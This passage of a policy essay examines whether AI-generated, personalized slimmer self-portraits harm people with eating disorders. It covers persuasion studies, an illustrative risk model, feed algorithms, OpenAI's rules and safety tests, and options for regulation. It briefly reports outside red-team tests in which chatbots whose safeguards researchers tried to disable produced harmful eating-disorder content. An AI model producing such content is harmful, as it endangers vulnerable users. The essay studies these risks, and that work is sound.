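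A user's motivation to get the picture she wants could make personalization more effective than it is in the experiments. An advertiser has to infer what a person wants, and a wrong guess can be worse than a generic message. In the meta-analysis, matching messages to people's motives had an average effect of r = 0.14 when researchers inferred the motives from nationality or membership in another group, and 0.17 when they measured them directly, although this difference was not significant. A user who describes the picture she wants leaves little to guess, and she can reject a picture she doesn't like and ask for another.

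Choosing among several versions of a message may make it more persuasive than using personal data does. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model produce at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. This added 2.32 points to the effect of openly available models, over five times the gain from personalization, and about 0.6 points to the effect of leading commercial models. A user who makes several portraits and keeps the one that motivates her most is doing something similar. She chooses by her own reaction instead of a prediction, and she has more control over the content than anyone in the persuasion experiments had.

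Shoppers already intend to buy something, much as people who request thinspiration already want to see it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) analyzed 1,207 people and found that shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored product when the AI personalized its case for that product more than its case for the alternatives (p = 0.004). This is only a correlation, and it may have been easier for the AI to personalize its case for products that already suited the shopper.

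Knowing that an AI has tailored content may not protect people much from being persuaded by it. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed how well the matched advertisements worked.

Repetition could also strengthen the effect. In one of the British experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, another of OpenAI's models. Suppose 40 percent of the effect survives each month, and another equally persuasive conversation follows every month. The total then approaches:

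1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

That is 1.67 times the effect of a single conversation. The effect might build up further in someone who looks at a portrait every day, unless she gets used to it. In the meta-analysis, matching had larger effects when people saw a message only once, which gives some reason to doubt that repetition helps. However, the experiments with repeated messages may have involved behavior that is harder to change.

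Few researchers have followed users of personalized AI over long periods. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the long-term effects of personalized language models, describes earlier research in which personalized AI had no effect on users' social and emotional health. AI that sought a relationship with users had some effect on their attachment to it. These findings concern conversation in general. A model that is harmless in most conversations can still be dangerous when a user asks it to encourage food restriction.

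The effect may also be smaller than in the experiments, because a person who already wants to be thin has less room to become more convinced. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, participants supported renewable energy so strongly at the start that the messages hardly changed their views. The correctly targeted message raised support by 0.41 points and the generic one by 1.07, and neither effect was significant.

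Salvi and colleagues' results do not establish whether the same limit applies. On topics about which people held strong opinions, the personalized GPT-4 no longer had a significant advantage over human opponents. But the estimated increase in the odds was still 64 percent, and each type of opponent took part in only 50 debates on those topics. The advantage there could be zero, or as large as on other topics.

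An image may still change behavior when it can't change attitudes much further. Two women can want equally to be thin, yet one restricts her food while the other eats because she is hungry, her family is watching or she also wants to get well. A picture that made thinness feel more urgent could lead the second woman to restrict too, without changing her answer when asked whether she wants to be thin.

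In the meta-analysis, matching had an effect below r = 0.10 in people at risk of a health condition and in patients with a diagnosis, about half the overall average or less. These are the groups closest to people with eating disorders, but their results may not apply to personalized thinspiration. The studies covered many conditions, and their messages presumably encouraged patients to look after their health. A person with anorexia may resist thinspiration much less than she would resist such messages, because thinspiration agrees with her illness.

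The room for persuasion also depends on the stage of the illness. Someone who has restricted her food for years may need no encouragement to continue, so a personalized picture might affect her little more than a magazine cover would. Someone in recovery may want to get well but also fear gaining weight. She decides whether to eat several times a day, and a portrait tailored to that fear could influence her decision. Neither the political nor the advertising experiments tested people with such conflicting motives.

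## Harm per image and harm in total

The sixth premise is that personalized images reach fewer people than mass media but still do more harm in total, because each image is more harmful. Whether that is true depends on how many people look at personalized images, how often they do, and how close they already are to an eating disorder.

### A worked example

Adding up small losses of body satisfaction doesn't show how many people become ill. If people's risk scores for eating disorders follow a bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations above the original average counts as a case, a population of a million starts with about 22,750 cases. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

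Suppose mass media ideals permanently raise the scores of the whole million by 0.2 standard deviations. The threshold is then only 1.8 standard deviations above the new average. The share of people beyond it rises from 2.28 to 3.59 percent, which adds about 13,200 cases. Personalized images have twice the effect, 0.4 standard deviations, but reach only 50,000 people. For any group:

added cases = N × [P(2 − s − d) − P(2 − s)]

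*N* is the number of people, *s* is how far above average they start, and *d* is the lasting shift. *P(x)* is the share of a bell curve that lies more than *x* standard deviations above its average.

| Source of the shift | People | Starting point (s) | Shift (d) | Added cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media ideal | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 13,200 |
| Personalized images, average users | 50,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 1,600 |
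| Personalized images, vulnerable users | 50,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 5,800 |

The vulnerable users are almost nine times as likely as members of the general population to become new cases, but the mass media ideal adds more than twice as many cases in total as personalized images do. To match that total, personalized images would have to reach about 411,000 average users or 114,000 vulnerable ones.

These results depend heavily on where the threshold lies. If it were three standard deviations above average, as it might be for a rarer and more severe illness, the mass media ideal would add about 1,200 cases, and personalized images would add about 1,600 among vulnerable users. Personalized images would then do more harm in total despite reaching a twentieth as many people.

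The example also assumes that everyone in a group shifts equally, although people react to idealized images very differently. If the mass media ideal raised the scores of a fifth of the million people by one standard deviation and left the rest unaffected, the average shift would still be 0.2 standard deviations, but the number of added cases would double to about 27,200.

The least realistic assumption is that the whole shift lasts. The usual drop of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in body satisfaction is momentary, and nobody knows how much of it turns into a lasting risk of illness. If a tenth of each shift lasted, the mass media ideal would add about 1,100 cases, and personalized images would add about 500 among vulnerable users. If a quarter of the shift from personalized images lasted, but still only a tenth of the shift from mass media, personalized images would add about 1,300 cases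 among vulnerable users, more than the mass media ideal. Personalized images could conceivably have a longer-lasting effect, since participants in the face-swapping study kept the fitter person in the videos as their goal after the novelty had worn off.

### How many people make idealized pictures of themselves

People create more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT's image tool and the image models that OpenAI offers to developers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reports that when ChatGPT gained a new image feature in 2025, over 130 million people tried it in about a week and made roughly five images each.

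These totals include pictures of every kind, from logos to cartoon cats. If one image in a hundred were an idealized picture of the user, people would be making 30 million of them a week with OpenAI's models alone, compared with 300,000 if it were one in 10,000. The premise could easily be true at the first rate and false at the second.

Surveys of ordinary photo editing give some idea of the demand. PetaPixel's *One Third of 18 to 25-Year-Olds Edit Their Photos for Social Media* (2024) reports that 33 percent of 778 young adults said they edited pictures of themselves before posting them, in a survey commissioned by an identity-security company. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which about 90 percent of young women said they used a filter or edited their photos. The British survey covered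 only women and counted any filter, which may explain much of the gap.

Even 33 percent is far more than the 5 percent of people reached by personalized images in the worked example. If 33 percent of one million average young adults had a lasting shift of 0.4, the model would give about 10,600 added cases, not far below the 13,200 from the mass media ideal. But editing can mean just brightening a photo, and most people who smooth their skin with a filter have not made their bodies look thinner.

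An idealized self-portrait can also have many viewers if its maker posts it. Her followers see a picture of a peer and may not know that she has edited it. Some of the total harm from these pictures could therefore fall on people who aren't depicted in them, through ordinary upward comparison.

### Repeated use by people who are already unwell

Distress about one's appearance could be both a cause and a result of using these tools. Ma and colleagues tested both directions by surveying 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart. Women who were more anxious about their appearance at the start used beauty filters more later, after adjustment for earlier filter use (standardized coefficient of 0.28). Women who used filters more at the start were also more anxious later, after adjustment for earlier anxiety (0.45).

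These are differences between women, so they don't show that any one woman becomes more anxious when she uses filters more. A general tendency towards negative emotions could increase both anxiety and filter use. Average anxiety fell from 3.38 to 3.10 on a five-point scale during the six months, while filter use hardly changed. Earlier filter use also correlated more strongly with later anxiety (0.57) than earlier anxiety did (0.47), which is unusual and a good reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact figures.

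Wang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *The longitudinal and reciprocal relationships between selfie activities and self-objectification*, also found signs of harm from repeated use. Among 767 Chinese adolescents, editing and viewing selfies generally predicted increases in self-objectification and appearance concerns over six months, but posting them did not.

A small experiment found nearly the opposite. According to *The effect of social media interventions on physical activity and dietary behaviours*, a systematic review, participants who posted edited photos had more thoughts typical of eating disorders afterwards, while those who edited photos without posting them had fewer. Each group had only about 20 people, and the benefit of editing alone is doubtful because the review gives a p-value of 0.03, but the test result printed beside it would normally correspond to about 0.23. By the next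 day, such thoughts had decreased regardless of what participants had done.

Sharma and Vidal (2023), in *A scoping literature review of the associations between highly visual social media*, describe a proposed feedback loop in which people edit photos because they are dissatisfied with their bodies, and editing then draws their attention to more flaws. They call the evidence on editing mixed, and it is especially thin for minors. Bozzola, Scarpato and colleagues (2024), in *Photo editing and the risk of anorexia nervosa among children and adolescents*, found only two studies that met their criteria, one of 101 girls and one of 4,209 adolescents. Both linked photo manipulation to eating problems, but neither could show which came first.

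Reverse causation affects the comparison in two opposite ways. Some users were already unwell, which makes the pictures look more harmful in surveys than they are. But if the pictures do cause harm, reverse causation also means they reach people closer to the threshold for illness.

A survey in the same systematic review gives a rough idea of how much closer. Of the people who posted edited photos, 10.0 percent scored above the cut-off for a probable eating disorder, compared with 5.5 percent of those who did not. If risk follows a bell curve, the two groups' averages differ by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the whole difference existed before anyone edited a photo, *s* in the worked example would be 0.3, and there would be about 2,600 extra cases among the 50,000 users. That is more than the 1,600 for average users, but well below the 5,800 for a group that starts one standard deviation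 above average.

Some users may also go on wanting to look like the edited picture. In the University of Newcastle's *Perfect bodies and perfect lives*, a 20-year-old woman interviewed said she had wanted to change her body in real life ever since she began editing it in photos, and that this led her to get lip and cheek filler. Her account is not evidence of how common this experience is.

### Feeds already personalize mass content

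Feed personalization makes it much less true that mass media show everyone the same thing, as this comparison has assumed so far. One person can see a video with millions of viewers once, while another sees it every evening.

The most detailed evidence comes from Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* They analyzed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of whom had anorexia nervosa, and 49 healthy people. Each person received an average of more than 11,000 videos, or about 380 a day, and few people would make that many AI portraits of themselves.

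*How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a newsletter article, quotes the main results. TikTok delivered 146 percent more appearance-oriented videos, 142 percent more exercise videos and 335 percent more dieting videos to the people with eating disorders than to the healthy group. It also delivered 4,343 percent more "toxic" videos, which resembled pro-anorexia content. That is about 44 times as many, but the total could still be small. If healthy users received one such video in 10,000, users with eating disorders would have received about 44 in 10,000, or less than half a percent of their feed.

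*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a later review, adds that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. The algorithm seems to respond to how long people watch as well as to what they like, so someone can receive more of these videos just by not looking away. The two groups spent the same amount of time on TikTok, so a study that measured only hours of use would have missed the difference in the videos they received.

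Meta, which owns Instagram, found a similar pattern among teenagers. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* (2025), a republished Reuters report, describes an internal study of 1,149 teenagers. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, content that displayed bodies, contained judgments about them, or related to disordered eating made up 10.5 percent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the others.

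The Meta figures also show why potency and reach can lead to different conclusions. If all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, the 926 outside the dissatisfied group would together have seen about 57 percent of this content, even though each of them saw less than a third as much of it as a teenager in that group.

Meta's researchers said they could not establish the direction of causation, because teenagers who already felt bad about themselves might have looked for such posts. A test with a new account reduces this problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) set up a YouTube account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Ireland and opened ten videos about eating disorders. Of the 100 videos that YouTube recommended beside them, the group judged 33 to be harmful eating-disorder content, and 72 concerned eating disorders or weight loss. An existing illness or earlier searches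 could not explain these recommendations, though opening the first videos signaled interest. The test shows what YouTube can recommend after a child opens such a video, but it does not measure how often children find one.

People with eating disorders can also be shown this content when they are looking for something else. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. Some said they had looked for recovery content but were drawn into cycles of weight-loss and beauty videos. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people with experience of disordered eating about being shown large amounts of similar content on TikTok. An image generator usually depends more on the user's requests than a feed does, so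 a person in recovery may find it easier to avoid.

Concentrated exposure of this kind could be the main reason to think personalized images do more total harm, but feeds also concentrate exposure. If a feed that repeatedly showed mass media ideals gave the 50,000 vulnerable people in the worked example a lasting shift of 0.4, the same as personalized images would, it would add the same 5,800 cases among them, on top of any harm to everyone else.

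### Generators take their ideals from mass media

Generators tend to reproduce the ideals in their training images, which weakens the comparison's assumption that personalized images and mass media ideals are separate sources of harm. Researchers led by Delaney Thibodeau coded 300 images of bodies and athletes made by Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (University of Toronto, 2025) reports that athletes were far more likely than non-athletes to have very low body fat and highly defined muscles. Women were more often young, blond and in revealing clothes, while men were more often shirtless and extremely muscular. Most of the people were young and white, and none had a visible disability.

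The researchers coded pictures and did not measure how viewers reacted. They also asked for general types of people, whereas someone who uploads her own photograph gives the generator a particular body to start from. The study is therefore better evidence of what a generator produces by default than of how it would alter a given user's photograph. But a user who asks only to look "better" doesn't specify what to change, so the generator's defaults may matter a great deal. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* (2026), Clare McGlynn, a professor who studies law and gender-based violence, warns that AI could intensify the harm of existing ideals by making such improvements feel seamless and inevitable.

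Influence can also go the other way. Katy Bruchmann told Axios that as very thin virtual influencers become more common, "the target changes for all the real people again". A virtual influencer is AI-generated, but everyone sees the same one, so it works as a mass media ideal. If people then ask generators to make them look like it and post the results, mass media ideals and personalized images influence each other.

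This makes it hard to divide the harm between the two sources. In the worked example, the mass media ideal alone would add about 660 cases among the 50,000 average users, and personalized images alone would add about 1,600. If the same people experienced both shifts, for a total of 0.6 standard deviations, the two together would add about 2,900 cases, some 640 more than the sum of their separate effects. The first shift brings more people close to the threshold, and the second takes them over it. Neither source would have caused those 640 cases alone, so removing either one would prevent them.

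## What current rules for image generators cover

A company that runs an image generator must decide which requests to refuse, usually without knowing why the user wants the picture. Its rules can depend on what the picture shows, what the user writes, who appears in the picture or who the user is. Personalization depends on how the person in the picture relates to the viewer, and OpenAI's published rules don't restrict a picture because it shows the user. If anything, they are more lenient about such pictures, because some uses of a person's likeness require that person's consent, which users can give for themselves.

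### What OpenAI prohibits

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services to promote or facilitate disordered eating, or to use someone's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about whether it is authentic. The policies apply across the company's products, so they cover images as well as text. They also prohibit using the services to promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors, or to shame minors for their body type or appearance.

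Suppose three women each ask an image generator for a picture of a thin body. Alice writes that she wants encouragement to restrict her food. Carla uploads a photograph of a colleague and wants a thinner version that she can pass off as real. Dana uploads a photograph of herself and asks to look slimmer. The rules clearly prohibit Alice's request because of its purpose and Carla's because the colleague hasn't agreed, but no rule clearly prohibits Dana's.

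But Dana may have anorexia and want the picture for the same reason as Alice. Read literally, the rule on disordered eating would then apply to her too, since she would be using the service to support her illness. OpenAI can't enforce the rule that way unless something reveals her purpose, and Winecoff and Klyman point out that users may not say they want an image as thinspiration. The policy also warns that people who break the rules may lose access to the service, which makes sense for someone who harasses others but is an odd response to a person who is ill.

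The Axios reporter who had ChatGPT slim a personal photograph in September 2026 made the same kind of request as Dana. The article mentions no illness and no request for an extreme body, so it suggests that the rules, as OpenAI applied them that day, allowed a moderate edit of one's own body, not that a safeguard failed. A single request can't show how often ChatGPT refuses such edits, or how thin a body has to be before it does.

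OpenAI's public rules may also be less strict than the ones its systems apply. When it published safety policies for other developers in March 2026, it said they did not reflect the full extent of its internal policies and safeguards. Users therefore can't be sure from the public rules which edits the generator will refuse.

Social media companies have their own rules, but these apply only when someone posts an image, so they don't cover a portrait that stays on its maker's phone. According to Axios, people who post AI-generated content on Meta's platforms can choose to label it as AI-generated, or Meta's system may do so. TikTok encourages creators to label content that AI has generated or significantly edited, and it may add a label itself. Axios still found unlabeled content that was probably AI-generated.

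### Extra protection for teenagers

OpenAI's rules for teenagers come closest to the experts' concern, because they mention standards of beauty as well as eating disorders. ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot with extra protections, may reduce "content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting, or body shaming", according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says this safeguard is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off themselves. OpenAI says the safeguard makes certain responses less likely but doesn't guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

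Users get this protection based on their age or OpenAI's estimate of it. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. An adult wrongly treated as a teenager can verify their age with a live selfie or an identity document. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version when it wasn't confident about someone's age.

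Rules based on age are much easier to write than rules based on vulnerability, but age is a poor substitute for vulnerability. A user with an eating disorder leaves the teen version once her verified age reaches 18, although her illness hasn't changed. Idealized images affect adult women too, but it is still reasonable to protect teenagers more, since they have had less time to learn to judge such images.

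The word "extreme" also limits the protection. A picture of an emaciated body presumably counts as extreme, but a picture of a 15-year-old with her waist slightly narrowed may not, even if she likes it so much that she starts to diet.

In 2025, OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, with an instruction to take extra care when discussing body image and disordered eating with users aged 13 to 17. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the update. The word "discussing" applies more clearly to a chatbot's answers than to a photo edit with little conversation.

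OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a setting that lets parents stop a teenager's ChatGPT account from creating or editing images at all. This would prevent slimmed self-portraits on that account, but also posters and cartoons. It works only if a parent links the accounts and sees image generation as a risk. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the new tools don't give families complete oversight.

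OpenAI has also written policies that other developers can use. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces six, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors". A developer gives a policy to a safety model, which checks whether a piece of content breaks it. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point. It worked on them with outside organizations, including Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families.

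These policies are difficult to apply to pictures because OpenAI formatted them for gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes as text-only. The models can process a teenager's request but not the original photograph or the generated image, which is a serious limitation when the request is only to look "better". OpenAI says the policies also work with other reasoning models, so a developer could use one that processes images, but would probably have to adapt the policy to assess bodies in them.

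The table shows how the main rules would apply if an adult asked for a moderately slimmer picture of herself.

| OpenAI's rule | What it depends on | Effect on the adult's request |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion or facilitation of disordered eating | The content and its purpose | Prohibits it if the purpose is harmful, but she may not reveal that |
| No misleading use of a likeness without consent | Who appears in the picture and whether they agreed | None, because she agrees |
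| No promotion of unhealthy dieting to minors, and no shaming of their bodies | Whether the content is aimed at a minor | None |
| Less content promoting extreme beauty standards | Whether the account has teen protections, and what the content promotes | None, unless OpenAI mistakes her for a teenager |

### How OpenAI checks and tests its generator

A picture must pass several automated checks before ChatGPT shows it to a user, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document published in September 2026. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded images, and later the generated picture. OpenAI also analyzes requests and uploaded images together to find potentially malicious edits.

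These checks have access to both the original photograph and the edited one, which provide much of the information needed to detect that a body has become thinner. But they screen for policy violations, and "malicious" fits a fake nude of somebody else better than a flattering picture of oneself. The main new risk described in the card is that more realistic pictures could make deepfakes more convincing, but Dana's portrait doesn't deceive anyone about her, at least until she posts it.

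The checks also mostly concern one request at a time. Winecoff and Klyman write that patients with eating disorders often lower their goal weight as they lose weight, and that generated images could keep reinforcing more extreme goals. Part of the danger is therefore how a person's requests change over weeks. OpenAI says it also monitors use more broadly, but biological threats are the only ones for which it describes looking for ongoing patterns of misuse, with human reviewers and account suspensions.

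To test the whole system, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce prohibited images and counted how many of those images a user would have seen. The rate was 1.09 percent for one version of the new model and 1.41 percent for the other, compared with 1.64 percent for the previous generator. None of these differences was statistically significant. Because OpenAI chose difficult prompts, the figures don't show how often ordinary users see prohibited images.

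The results cover nine categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, but none for eating disorders or body image. In the self-harm category, prohibited pictures got through for 1.13 percent of prompts with both versions of the new model and 1.51 percent with the old one. These percentages are consistent with a set of 265 prompts, which would mean that failures fell from four to three.

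The overall failure rate for self-harm could be low even if the rate for eating disorders were high. If 10 of the 265 prompts concerned eating disorders and all three failures came from those 10, the failure rate for eating disorders would be 30 percent, but the rate for the whole category would still be 1.13 percent. This example is invented, and the real rate for eating disorders could just as well be zero.

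Even a separate category would not show whether personalized images are safe, because the test counts violations of OpenAI's own policy. If the policy allows an adult to generate a slimmer picture of herself, an automated grader will record that picture as safe. A generator could therefore get a perfect score and still produce harmful pictures that the policy allows.

These figures are also for a model that is no longer the newest. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, lists one for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

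### Outside tests and a gap in a benchmark

The best-known outside test is from 2023, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried three chatbots and three image generators. It reported harmful eating-disorder content in 41 percent of 180 responses. That figure combines ordinary requests to chatbots, requests to chatbots that used known tricks for disabling their safeguards, and requests to image generators, with 60 responses of each kind:

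(14 + 40 + 19) / 180 ≈ 41 percent

More than half of the harmful responses came from the chatbots whose safeguards the researchers had tried to disable. Excluding all 60 responses from those chatbots, 33 out of 120 responses were harmful, or 27.5 percent. For image generators alone, the rate was 19 out of 60, or 32 percent.

The researchers judged the output harmful for 2 of 20 prompts with OpenAI's DALL-E, 6 with Midjourney and 11 with Stability AI's DreamStudio. Twenty prompts are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of similar requests, DALL-E's true rate could have been from about 1 to 32 percent. Only three of the harmful image responses came with a warning, compared with 94 percent of the harmful chatbot responses.

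The companies' policies differed too. OpenAI already prohibited content that promoted eating disorders. Midjourney asked users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content", but a polished portrait of a very thin model might not break that rule, because it concerns only how a picture looks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate called Stability AI's policy unclear. Generators with clearer policies produced fewer harmful pictures, but with only three companies, this could easily be a coincidence. Even under OpenAI's explicit rule, the chatbot ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 4 of 20 ordinary prompts, and to all 20 when the researchers tried to disable its safeguards.

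All the prompts for image generators asked for general body types or for images that glorified thinness. None included a photograph or description of a user. The 32 percent figure therefore applies only to new versions of an impersonal ideal and doesn't measure how readily generators would alter a particular person's body. The researchers did find interest in personalized images on an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users. One user planned to make a lot of "personalized thinspo" once the tools became good at faces, which they now are.

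The 10 percent for DALL-E in 2023 and the 1.13 percent in OpenAI's 2026 test come from tests too different to show whether the problem has shrunk by nine tenths. A campaign group chose the prompts and judged the pictures in the first test, while OpenAI did both in the second, which covered self-harm in general.

The same group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, later tested ChatGPT. *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that within minutes of simple interactions, the chatbot produced instructions related to disordered eating, self-harm and substance abuse. This is evidence that a written policy doesn't prevent every harmful answer, but it doesn't show how image generators handle a user's photograph, because instructions and pictures go through different checks.

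Standard benchmarks could fill this gap because they let outsiders compare models on the same prompts. But Winecoff and Klyman found that the first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, defined its eating-disorder category as content that enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm. The definition explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors for eating disorders. A model could therefore score well while producing images that made people dislike their bodies.

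They add that many lists of AI risks classify eating disorders as self-harm, which makes it hard to tell how well safeguards work for eating disorders specifically. OpenAI's 2026 system card has the same problem. The self-harm label fits a picture that openly glorifies starvation, but it fits Dana's portrait poorly because nobody in the picture is hurting herself and Dana may not intend any harm.

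### Laws on retouching, children and AI

Laws that deal directly with altered bodies mostly regulate advertising. France's June 2023 law on commercial influencers requires a label on promotional images edited with software to make a figure thinner or larger or to change a face. It requires a different label if AI produced the face or body. Since July 2022, Norway has required labels on advertisements, including paid posts by influencers, in which retouching has changed the shape, size or skin of a person's body.

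Neither law would apply to a picture that Dana makes for herself and keeps. If she were an influencer and used it to sell leggings, she would have to label it in either country. The label would be for her followers, and experiments have found that labels do little to protect viewers' body image.

OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* summarizes the content that Britain's Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children, including content that encourages or promotes eating disorders and content that promotes body stigma. As passed in 2023, the Act mainly covers search engines and services where people can come across other users' content. A thinspiration portrait that a teenager posts on a social network could therefore fall under it, but a portrait that a generator shows only to the person who asked for it fits the Act poorly. OpenAI's example of its own measures concerns search results in ChatGPT.

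Even when the Act covers a service, it applies to a picture of a slim body only if the picture encourages or promotes an eating disorder or promotes body stigma, not merely if it makes someone unhappy. Instagram is full of images of idealized bodies that do neither in any obvious way, and those are the images that lowered body satisfaction in most of the experiments.

Australia's online safety codes, which the eSafety Commissioner registered in 2025, also aim to keep minors away from harmful material, including material on disordered eating. They extend to some AI chatbots, so they can apply to what a system gives a child in private as well as what other people post. They therefore come closer than the British Act to covering a generated self-portrait, but they would not protect an adult with anorexia.

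Courts can also impose rules on a single company. TechRepublic reports that in August 2026 a court in New Mexico ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including protections involving AI chatbots.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems used by adults as well as children. It prohibits systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, to distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An app that detected a user's eating disorder and sent her ever thinner pictures of herself to keep her subscribed might fall under this prohibition. It is much harder to argue that a general-purpose generator manipulates or exploits her if it makes such pictures at her request.

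The AI Act's transparency rules would apply to some private pictures. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial, unless the tool only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. A fully generated portrait would need such a mark even if only its maker ever saw it. People and organizations that use AI have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, but the Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so Dana wouldn't have to label her picture herself.

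OpenAI already adds two such marks to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5: metadata that records where the file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks can help a newspaper or a social network identify a fake, but Dana already knows her picture is artificial.

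## How safety policies could take personalization into account

Most existing rules judge a picture by what it shows or by the purpose the user reveals, and personalization causes problems for both approaches. Suppose an image generator produces two pictures of slim women in swimsuits. One shows an invented person, and most viewers will hardly notice it. The other is a photograph of Dana, from the earlier example, altered to make her look slimmer. Dana has anorexia and looks at the picture before every meal. A moderator who saw both pictures would have no reason to treat them differently, so a rule about visible content must either allow both or prohibit both.

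The evidence supports only a narrow version of this argument. It gives more reason to worry that people will imitate an idealized picture of themselves than that the picture will make them feel worse. A policy based on this evidence would focus on extreme thinness, repeated use and people who already want to restrict what they eat, and would leave most flattering portraits alone.

Extreme thinness is hard to define. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard (2018) asks of Instagram pictures that emphasize people's bones when a body becomes "too bony" and whether posting such a picture is enough to count as promotion. The picture alone isn't enough to decide, because a thin person may just be showing what she looks like.

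A rule about pictures of the requester is also hard to apply because a generator usually can't determine whether an uploaded photograph shows the requester. Dana could be uploading a picture of her sister. A company could compare each upload with a verified selfie, but it would then need facial data on millions of people to regulate mostly harmless pictures. It is simpler to apply the same rule to every uploaded photograph of a real person. That rule would miss pictures generated from users' written descriptions of themselves, though these usually resemble the users less.

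### Refusing or limiting changes to a body

The bluntest option is to refuse every request to make the body in an uploaded photograph slimmer. This would prevent some exposure to such images without requiring any information about the user's health. But no published trial has tested whether it would reduce symptoms of eating disorders, and it would also refuse adults who just want to look slimmer in a holiday picture. Adults are free to do much riskier things than look at an edited photograph of themselves. Autonomy is a weaker reason to allow the edit when an illness distorts the choice, but a blanket refusal treats ill and healthy users alike.

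It would also miss personalized pictures of the heavier bodies that some people with a history of anorexia use as a warning to themselves.

People who want this content badly enough may look for it elsewhere. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes a study in which Stevie Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted searches for some of their usual terms in 2012, people largely stopped using those terms but replaced them with new ones. Posts with the new terms received 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments. This doesn't prove that the restrictions made the communities more active, because the people who switched may already have been the most committed members.

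If an image generator refuses someone's request, she can use a slimming app or an open model that runs on her own computer without the company's checks. The refusal might still help a person who was only curious, or who would lose the urge before finding another tool. It would probably help the most determined users least, and they include some of the people at greatest risk.

Strict rules can also hurt people who are trying to recover. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. One woman, whom they call Grace, was using Instagram to document her attempts to regain weight. Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin, and she felt "unworthy to be seen". Another woman had reread her old posts during recovery and noticed that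 she was having fewer obsessive thoughts. Others lost the only people they could talk to about their illness.

These interviews show that removal can do harm, but not how often, because everyone interviewed had experienced removal. The interviews did not seek out people whom moderation had spared from seeing a harmful post. People also lose less when a generator refuses to make a picture than when a platform deletes their diary or support group. Grace's selfie is the closest parallel to image generation. A generator would repeat Instagram's mistake if it refused to change the background of a thin woman's photograph because her body looked unhealthy.

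A company could instead limit how far a generator may alter a body, by restricting either the size of the change or the thinness of the result. A limit on the change would still let a dangerously thin woman make herself look slightly thinner. A limit on the result would still let a larger woman make herself look much thinner, although people with larger bodies can also have severe restrictive eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, an educator and activist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, had an eating disorder that went undiagnosed for 19 years.

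Using both limits would close some of these gaps, provided that users could always leave a body as it was. Software can already estimate body shape from a photograph, so it could compare the original with the generated image, though loose clothing would make the estimates less reliable. It should always measure the change from the original photograph, so that a series of small edits can't add up to a large one. Where to set the limits is mostly guesswork, because none of the experiments described so far randomly assigned people to see smaller or larger changes in a generated portrait and then tracked what they ate.

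### Stricter rules for minors

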